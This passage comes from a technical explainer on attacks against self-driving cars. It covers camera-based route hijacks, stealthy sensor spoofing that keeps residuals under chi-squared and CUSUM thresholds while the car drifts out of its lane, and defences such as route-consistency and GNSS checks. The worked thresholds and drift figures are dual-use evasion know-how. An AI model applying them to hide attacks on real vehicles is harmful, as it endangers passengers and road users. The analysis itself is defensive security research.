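The lead vehicle accounts for part of the smoothness. Sun and colleagues explain that it tries to keep a constant distance, so the car behind seldom needs to brake hard. A comparison with normal driving behind a harmless vehicle would have separated this effect from the display's.

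The only visible difference is at the stop signs, where the following car has to stop behind the lead vehicle and then again at the line. In both violations it stopped only once. With so few signs, this could be chance. Even if the attack had no effect, both violations would fall in the same column at least 44% of the time.

A range or rate check would probably not detect this kind of hijack. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the car drove straight on when it should have turned left. With the wheelbase and steering ratio assumed in the first section, a left turn with a radius of 10 m takes about 230° of steering wheel rotation and driving straight takes almost none, so the hijacked car steered less than it should have. A wrong turn would also pass a range check, because the check has to allow 230° in both directions at the speed of such a turn.

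Each change of pattern could still cause a small jump in the planned path that totals for a whole drive would not show. Sun and colleagues did not run a range check, a rate check or any other test on the car's actions.

The only defence they tested, local gradients smoothing (LGS), works on the image. It weakens areas where brightness changes very sharply from pixel to pixel, as it often does in adversarial patches. On 14 routes, LGS reduced successful hijacks from 13 to 9. It did better than image filters did against the dirty road patch, but the attack still succeeded on almost two thirds of the routes.

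### Comparing the turn with the route

A smooth right turn is wrong only if the planned route goes left. The missing test would therefore compare the turns the car takes with its planned route. LaneGuard also uses a map route, but it does not record which road the car took.

The simplest check measures the distance from the car to the nearest point on its planned route and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a limit. Simulators already use such limits to end failed drives. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a run ends when the agent is more than 30 m from its assigned route. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of why driving models fail at turns, gives a limit of 10 m for HUGSIM, a simulator built from recorded drives.

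Suppose the route turns left on a curve of radius R and the car drives straight on. Once it is s metres past the point where the two paths separate, its distance from the route is

√(R² + s²) − R.

With R = 10 m, the car is 10 m from the route after driving 17 m and 30 m from it after driving 39 m. At a fork where the roads separate at 15°, the car is only s·sin 15° from the route after driving a distance s, so it reaches the 10 m and 30 m limits after 39 m and 116 m.

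A check on the planned path can react earlier. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) scores four-second plans with a test called NAVI, which a plan passes if its last waypoint lies in a lane on the commanded route. The next table applies this idea to a car at 8 m/s (29 km/h), with a 10 m limit instead of lane boundaries. Times start when the car reaches the point where the paths separate.

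| Alarm condition | Missed left turn | Wrong branch of a 15° fork |
|---|---|---|
| End of a four-second plan is 10 m off the route | 1.8 s before | 0.8 s after |
| Car is 10 m off the route | 2.2 s after | 4.8 s after |
| Car is 30 m off the route | 4.8 s after | 14.5 s after |

The first row is a best case, which applies only if the attack has already changed the plan by then. In the illustrated hijack, the car still drifted left towards its planned turn as it approached the intersection, and the screen then switched patterns to correct the drift. The car's plan might have passed the check until about a second before the turn.

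The 30 m limit could trigger an alarm too late on the shortest attack routes. These averaged 68 m, so if the intersection was halfway, the car had only 34 m left after it. On the longer routes, either limit should trigger an alarm well before the car reaches the attacker's destination, provided the car keeps its original route for comparison.

Another option is to track the turn itself with a gyroscope, which measures how fast the car's heading changes. Adding up its readings through an intersection gives the total turn. Wu and colleagues count a change of more than 30° as a turn when they label intersections. A car turning at 5 m/s on a 10 m radius changes heading by 29° per second, so the check would detect a turn that isn't on the route after about one second, before the car has left the intersection. A missed turn takes longer to detect because the check has to wait until the car should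 have turned.

The check must also match each manoeuvre to the right instruction. The benchmark in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) does this by distance, with each instruction active from a set point along the route until the next one begins. It counts a missed lane change or a change into the wrong lane as a failure. A monitor built this way could detect a hijack that starts with a lane change, such as one towards a motorway exit, before the roads separate.

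All of these checks need a planned route. Lane-keeping systems often have none, because the driver makes the turns, so the checks are mainly useful for robotaxis and other cars that navigate by themselves.

### When the route changes

In CARLA's competition, the assigned route stays fixed for the whole run. On a real trip, navigation software usually computes a new route soon after the car leaves the old one. If the check uses only the latest route, the mismatch then disappears, and an alarm as slow as the one at the fork, which took 14.5 seconds, might never sound.

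The check could store the route that was valid when the car entered each intersection and compare the turn with that route, even if the navigation later changes it. This would separate hijacks from ordinary route changes, because when a road is closed or a passenger changes the destination, the route changes before the car turns, whereas in a hijack the car takes the wrong road first and the new route follows. The software would also have to log route changes in a way that the driving network can't trigger by missing a turn.

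However, the events in an ordinary driving error happen in the same order as in a hijack. Gao and colleagues tested six published driving models, without any attack, on 269 turns in three simulators. They counted a turn as not taken if the car turned less than a third of the required angle or took the wrong exit. The model WA-JEPA did not take 42% of the turns in one simulator and 20% in another. The model garage did not take at most 3% of the turns in each simulator, although it often failed turns in other ways.

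The plan check would have the same problem. Wu and colleagues gave planners every possible command at each intersection, including directions the human driver had not taken. A leading planner, Hydra-MDP, failed to follow 30% of the commands, and their own best version failed to follow 12%. An alarm based on NAVI would have flagged all of these failures even though no attacker was present.

Such alarms correctly indicate that the car is leaving its route, but not why. Even if a model misses only 3% of turns, about a quarter of trips with ten turns would include at least one miss, and hardly any of those trips would involve an attack.

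Counting repeated misses would better separate attacks from ordinary errors. If misses were independent, a 3% miss rate would produce two in a row in about one of every 1,100 pairs of turns, and WA-JEPA's 20% rate would do so in one of every 25. In practice, a confusing junction layout or poor visibility could cause several misses close together. Waiting for a second miss also lets a hijacked car drive on to the next intersection. Because the attacker can't see the new route, that route will sometimes match the attacker's direction by chance, which would interrupt the count.

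A measure of progress would survive rerouting. Let r₀ be the shortest road distance to the destination at the start of the trip, d the distance driven so far and r the shortest distance that remains. The detour is then

E = d + r − r₀.

E stays at zero while the car follows a shortest route. If the car drives 150 m the wrong way and has to come back, E is 300 m, and computing a new route does not reset it. But in a grid of streets, going straight instead of turning left may be just as short, so E can stay at zero through the first missed turn. The check would also miss a hijack that ends at a place on the way to the real destination, because only the unplanned stop would look wrong. Legitimate detours around traffic would raise E, so the check would have to allow for them.

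Sun and colleagues also recommend defences that test consistency over long stretches of driving, using maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but they did not build one. Nobody appears to have published detection or false positive rates for such a check against a route hijack.

JackZebra attacks the car through its camera and does not alter the position signal. An attacker who also sent false satellite signals could make the car appear to be on its planned route. In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) detect false positions by comparing turns in the satellite track with turns indicated by the camera and motion sensors. On recorded drives with simulated false signals, their detector caught every wrong-turn attack. They exclude attacks on the camera, but the motion sensors alone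 could expose the combined attack, for example if the satellite track shows a left turn that the gyroscope did not measure.

Pulling over immediately after an alarm could leave the passenger stopped just behind the attacker. Dropping back may be safer, since at twice the distance the screen appears half as wide in the camera image and probably has less influence. If the car then returns to its route by itself, that would also suggest that the vehicle ahead caused the deviation.

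## Sensor errors too small for a residual detector

Every threshold check lets some errors through, and they accumulate in the car's sideways position. An attacker who controls those errors precisely enough could move a car out of its lane without raising an alarm. This is the most general argument against threshold checks, because a tighter threshold slows the drift but does not stop it. The argument applies even to detectors that compare every sensor reading with a model of the car's motion.

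### From residual to alarm

A car measures several quantities at once, such as its position in the lane, its heading and its yaw rate. A Kalman filter predicts all of them from its estimate of the car's state and the latest steering command. The residual z is the list of differences between the measured and predicted values. To turn it into a single number, the detector computes

g = zᵀS⁻¹z,

where S is the covariance matrix of the residual. It records how much each difference normally varies and how the differences vary together. With one sensor, S is the variance σ², so g = (z/σ)².

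Murguia and Ruths explain that if the noise is Gaussian and there is no attack, g follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of measurements. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold that the designer takes from this distribution. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.6 with one measurement and 11.3 with three. This chi-squared test judges each time step separately. If CUSUM is used to accumulate g over time, its allowance must be larger than the number of measurements.

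The filter also uses the residual to correct itself:

new estimate = prediction + K·z,

where the gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. A false measurement therefore shifts the estimate even when it is too small to raise an alarm.

### Small residuals, growing displacement

The settings in this example are invented. A camera measures the car's lateral position 20 times a second. The residual normally has σ = 5 cm, and the gain is 0.1. CUSUM adds up absolute residuals, with an allowance of 5 cm and a threshold of 60 cm.

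If every reading lies a fixed distance to the right of the filter's prediction, the filter moves its estimate a tenth of that distance to the right in each frame. The controller keeps the estimate in the lane centre, so it steers the real car left by the same amount.

| Steady residual | Change in CUSUM total per frame | Sideways drift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | None | 4 cm/s | Reaches the lane line after 18 s, no alarm |
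| 4 cm | None | 8 cm/s | Reaches the lane line after 9 s, no alarm |
| 6 cm | +1 cm | 12 cm/s | Alarm after 3.1 s, 37 cm off centre |
| 10 cm | +5 cm | 20 cm/s | Alarm after 0.7 s, 13 cm off centre |

In the first two rows, each residual is below the allowance, so the CUSUM total stays at zero while the car drifts 0.735 m to the line of a highway lane. At 20 m/s, a drift of 8 cm/s requires a heading error of only 0.2°, which a steering check would not detect.

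The error in the reading grows to more than 70 cm by the time the car reaches the line, but the prediction moves with the reading, so the residual stays small. A fixed sensor offset does far less harm. If the camera sits 4 cm off centre, the filter absorbs the offset within a few seconds, the residual returns to zero, and the car drives 4 cm to one side.

These rows leave out noise, which an attacker can remove only by replacing the whole reading. A 1 cm shift on top of the usual noise raises the average absolute residual from 3.99 to 4.07 cm, still below the allowance. CUSUM alarms would become more frequent but, with independent Gaussian noise, would still be hours apart on average, while the car would reach the line in 37 seconds.

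Murguia and Ruths derive a ceiling on the error that an attacker can cause without any alarm, and the ceiling is lower for CUSUM than for the chi-squared test. It holds only for systems in which errors die out by themselves. ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove what happens otherwise. If a fraction λ of an error survives each time step, a constant push c builds up to

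c(λ + λ² + λ³ + …).

With λ = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 9c. Lateral position has λ = 1 because nothing in the car's mechanics returns the car to the lane centre, so the sum grows by c every step without limit.

### Attacks hidden from every detector

A better detector might catch attacks that CUSUM misses, so *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) examines when an attack can evade every detector. The paper calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm under attack than without one. An attack is ε-stealthy if it never increases any detector's alarm probability by more than ε. With ε = 0.02, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag the attack at most 3% of the time.

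This is much stricter than evading one particular detector. It depends on the whole sequence of measurements, whose probability distribution is P without an attack and Q with one. An attack is ε-stealthy if

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/(1 − ε²)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. If it is zero, the measurements contain no evidence of the attack, so no amount of computing power will find any.

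An attack of this kind is effective if the controlled car returns to the lane centre after a small disturbance and the uncontrolled car drifts away from it. Lane keeping meets both conditions. The false readings describe an imaginary car driving normally in the middle of the lane, and the controller steers for that car while the real one drifts away. A detector could see only a small mismatch at the start, which the controller soon removes. Khazraei and colleagues therefore conclude that a controller that corrects errors faster makes the attack easier to hide.

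The attacker must know how the car responds to steering, but doesn't need to know the noise statistics or the network that interprets the images. If the system is strongly nonlinear, the attacker also needs a good running estimate of the car's true state, and the attack becomes easier to detect as that estimate gets worse. The attacker doesn't need the estimate if the system is nearly linear, such as a car making small corrections in its lane.

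Khazraei and colleagues tested such an attack on a simulated car driving at 25 m/s. A neural network steered using camera images and a heading sensor, while a chi-squared test and CUSUM monitored the heading and the position estimated from the images. They set both detectors to a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 1,000 runs, the average number of alarms was the same before and during the attack, although the car left the centre of the road.

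The attack started with a heading error of 0.001 radians (0.06°), a tenth of the sensor's normal noise. At 25 m/s, that error moves a car 2.5 cm sideways per second, so the car would take about 29 seconds to reach a highway lane line.

The result depends mainly on the attacker altering both inputs that the detectors use and keeping them consistent with each other throughout the drive. Khazraei and colleagues prove that suitable images exist, but not that an attacker can easily produce them. They doubt that physical spoofing could deliver such images, and instead assume that the attacker has broken into the camera's software or its connection to the controller. The simulated detectors had no satellite position or map to compare with. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an attack to succeed, so a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable.

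### One false signal on a simulated car

Two studies from late 2026 drop the assumption that the attacker knows the car's dynamics. In both, the attacker learns normal behaviour from recorded messages on the car's internal network, which often cannot verify who sent a message. The attacker then falsifies only the car's reported lateral position, leaving the yaw rate and heading unaltered.

The November study is *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, by ud din and Ahmed (2026). The October study, by ud din and colleagues, contains the proof above. Both simulate the same small electric car changing lanes at 20 km/h, with a corridor extending 0.9 m to either side of its intended path. All detectors had a nominal false alarm rate of 1% per reading.

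| Result | November study | October study |
|---|---|---|
| Largest departure | 1.25 m | 2.51 m |
| Time outside the corridor | 9.21 of 9.6 s under attack | 3.37 s |
| Alarms, chi-squared test | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Alarms, learned detectors that see only the false signal | Not tested | 0.1% |
| Alarms, learned detectors that see all three signals | 1.6–2.4% | 23–28% |

The November attack triggered alarms at close to the nominal rate on every monitor. (One of the paper's tables gives 1.27 m and 9.22 s instead of the figures above.) An attacker with full knowledge of the car, filter and detector did no better, with a departure of 1.25 m and an alarm rate of up to 2.2%. Cruder attacks were easy to catch. When the attacker sent random values, the learned detectors flagged almost every reading.

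The chi-squared test was weak even against some crude attacks. When the attacker froze the reported position at one value, the car ended up 64 m from its path, but the test flagged only 4.6% of readings.

These percentages may make the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it is. The simulated car takes 1,000 readings a second, so a 1% rate means ten false alarms a second, too many to act on individually. A practical monitor would count alarms over several seconds. Over the 9.6-second attack, the nominal rate would produce 96 alarms and a 2.4% rate about 230. If alarms were independent, that difference would be far too large to be chance. In practice they cluster, and because the detectors had never seen this manoeuvre, the count without an attack could also be higher than 96. The paper does not report a test based on alarm counts, and its results average only three simulated runs.

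The October attack pushed the car twice as far but was much easier to detect. The three learned detectors that received the unaltered signals flagged roughly a quarter of readings, about 25 times the nominal rate, although the paper describes the attack as evading all five detectors. Under Khazraei and colleagues' definition, the attack is not stealthy for any ε below about 0.27. Two of the three had been trained on labelled examples of this attack, but the third had not and still flagged 24% of readings.

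In the chi-squared results, the average of g fell from 3.01 in normal driving to 2.21 under attack, perhaps because the generated readings were smoother than real sensor noise. A test that flags only large values would miss this drop, but one that also flags unusually small residuals might catch it.

The October study's hardware test involved cruise control, not steering. The researchers connected a simulated truck to a real vehicle network and falsified its signals in real time. Over a run of about 1,000 seconds on gentle hills, the truck's speed deviated from normal by up to 7.7 km/h, while the residual exceeded its threshold in only 0.43% of readings. The attack can therefore keep up with real network timing. No study has yet shown a full-size car leaving its lane this way.

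ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risk in cars, rates an attack by its impact and feasibility. Using this standard, ud din and Ahmed found that their attack got the same top risk score as four crude ones that their monitors caught. They propose reducing the score by the share of readings that the best monitor flags.

### Which sensors leave room for an attack

A designer can rule out some hidden attacks through the choice of sensors. Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026), in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, analyse attacks that move the car through false actuator commands while the measured outputs stay unchanged. Control engineers call these zero dynamics attacks. Whether a car allows them depends on what it measures:

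| Measured quantity | Hidden motion |
|---|---|
| Yaw rate only | Possible, but dies out |
| Lateral acceleration only | Possible, and can grow in some cars |
| Both | Impossible in the model |

With lateral acceleration alone, the hidden motion grows if aC_f > bC_r, where a and b are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and C_f and C_r are the stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres, meaning how strongly they resist sliding sideways. In the hatchback that Eslami and colleagues simulated, the motion shrinks by almost two thirds every 0.3 seconds. With their figures, it would grow only if the rear tyres lost more than about 23% of their stiffness, which wear or a slippery road could cause.

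An attack also becomes visible if the actuator can't deliver the full false command, because the effects no longer cancel out in the measurements. Covert attacks are harder to stop because the attacker alters commands and sensor readings together, and can plan within the actuator's limits if they know them. But the accuracy of the false readings depends on the attacker's model. In a detailed vehicle simulation, a simple linear model left a small difference between the readings under attack and normal ones. Eslami and colleagues did not test whether this difference would trigger a detector.

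Measuring both yaw rate and lateral acceleration would not expose the slow drift that Khazraei and colleagues describe, because both are zero when a car crosses its lane diagonally in a straight line. Their analysis covers lateral velocity and yaw rate but not the car's position in the lane, where the error accumulates.

### Why a printed patch is a different threat

The attackers in these studies change digital values exactly and continuously, which a printed road patch may not be able to do. A patch changes only the camera image, so a heading sensor's readings stay correct. The patch's pattern is fixed once printed, so it cannot adapt to noise or to small steering corrections. The patch that Sato and colleagues tested produced a steering request of 24.5°, far larger than a heading error of 0.06°.

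The patch would also have to be very long. A car with a heading error of 0.001 radians travels 735 m before it reaches the lane line, whatever its speed, and that is about 20 times the length of the longest patch in Sato and colleagues' main tests. JackZebra's screen comes closer to what the theory requires because it stays in view and its patterns can change, but the target car often did not steer as the attacker intended.

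The theory therefore does not prove that road patches can defeat every residual detector. A detector that catches road patches may still offer little protection against someone who has broken into the car's network.

### Limiting the undetected drift

Detection rates alone don't show how much harm a missed attack could do. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues attacked a water treatment plant with random false data and found that a stateful test easily caught every attempt. They argue that such results overstate how well a detector works, since a careful attacker would stay below its threshold. They propose measuring a detector by the greatest damage an undetected attacker can cause at a given false alarm rate.

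For CUSUM in the invented example, this limit is easy to calculate. If there has been no alarm after n frames, the absolute residuals add up to at most nb + h, where b is the allowance and h the threshold. The lateral error is then at most

K(nb + h) = 0.5n + 6 cm.

The next table compares this with the chi-squared test, using the same sensor and filter and assuming independent Gaussian noise.

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Fastest undetected drift | Earliest undetected lane departure |
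|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 5% false alarms | 1 s | 20 cm/s | 3.7 s |
| Chi-squared, 1% | 5 s | 26 cm/s | 2.9 s |
| Chi-squared, 1 in 72,000 | 1 hour | 43 cm/s | 1.7 s |
| CUSUM | Several hours | 10 cm/s | 6.8 s |

Making the chi-squared test usable lets the attacker move the car faster. With CUSUM, the designer can reduce false alarms by raising h, which adds only a fixed amount to the error. Raising h from 60 to 90 cm adds 3 cm. Lowering the allowance helps less, because it has to stay above the average absolute residual of 4 cm, so a drift of 8 cm/s would still go undetected. The designer could also lower K, but the filter would then be slower to correct errors that no attack caused.

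The extra time is useful if a driver or another system can react. In 6.8 seconds, an attentive driver may notice the car approaching the line and steer back, but a driverless car needs another source of information to do the same.

Other tests look for patterns that CUSUM ignores. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check that residuals vary randomly, and *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses their signs. In normal driving, about half the residuals should be positive. The 1 cm shift on top of 5 cm of noise would raise that to 58%. If frames were independent, the count of positive residuals would be three standard deviations above normal after about 18 seconds, when the car would be 36 cm off centre and still well short of the lane line. But such a test would fail against the attack by Khazraei and colleagues,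 which leaves no lasting bias in the residual.

An unaltered position sensor would catch that attack too, because the drift grows while the sensor's error does not. If the car's satellite positioning and map were accurate enough to raise an alarm at a 30 cm disagreement, a drift of 2.5 cm/s would trigger it after 12 seconds, with the car still in its lane. Smartphone-grade positioning would be far too coarse. LD3, a check by Shen and colleagues, already compares lane detection with positioning in this way.

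An unaltered heading sensor is less useful against a slow drift. It would have to detect an error of 0.06° relative to the road, and the map or camera that supplies the road's direction may not be that accurate.

Even imperfect monitors limit the damage. In the November study, an attacker who did not try to avoid detection could push the car 4.60 m off its path. Staying hidden reduced that to 1.25 m, which is still enough to leave the lane. Message authentication would address the cause more directly by letting the controller reject altered readings before they reach the filter. It would not protect against false data from a compromised sensor, because that data would carry a valid signature.
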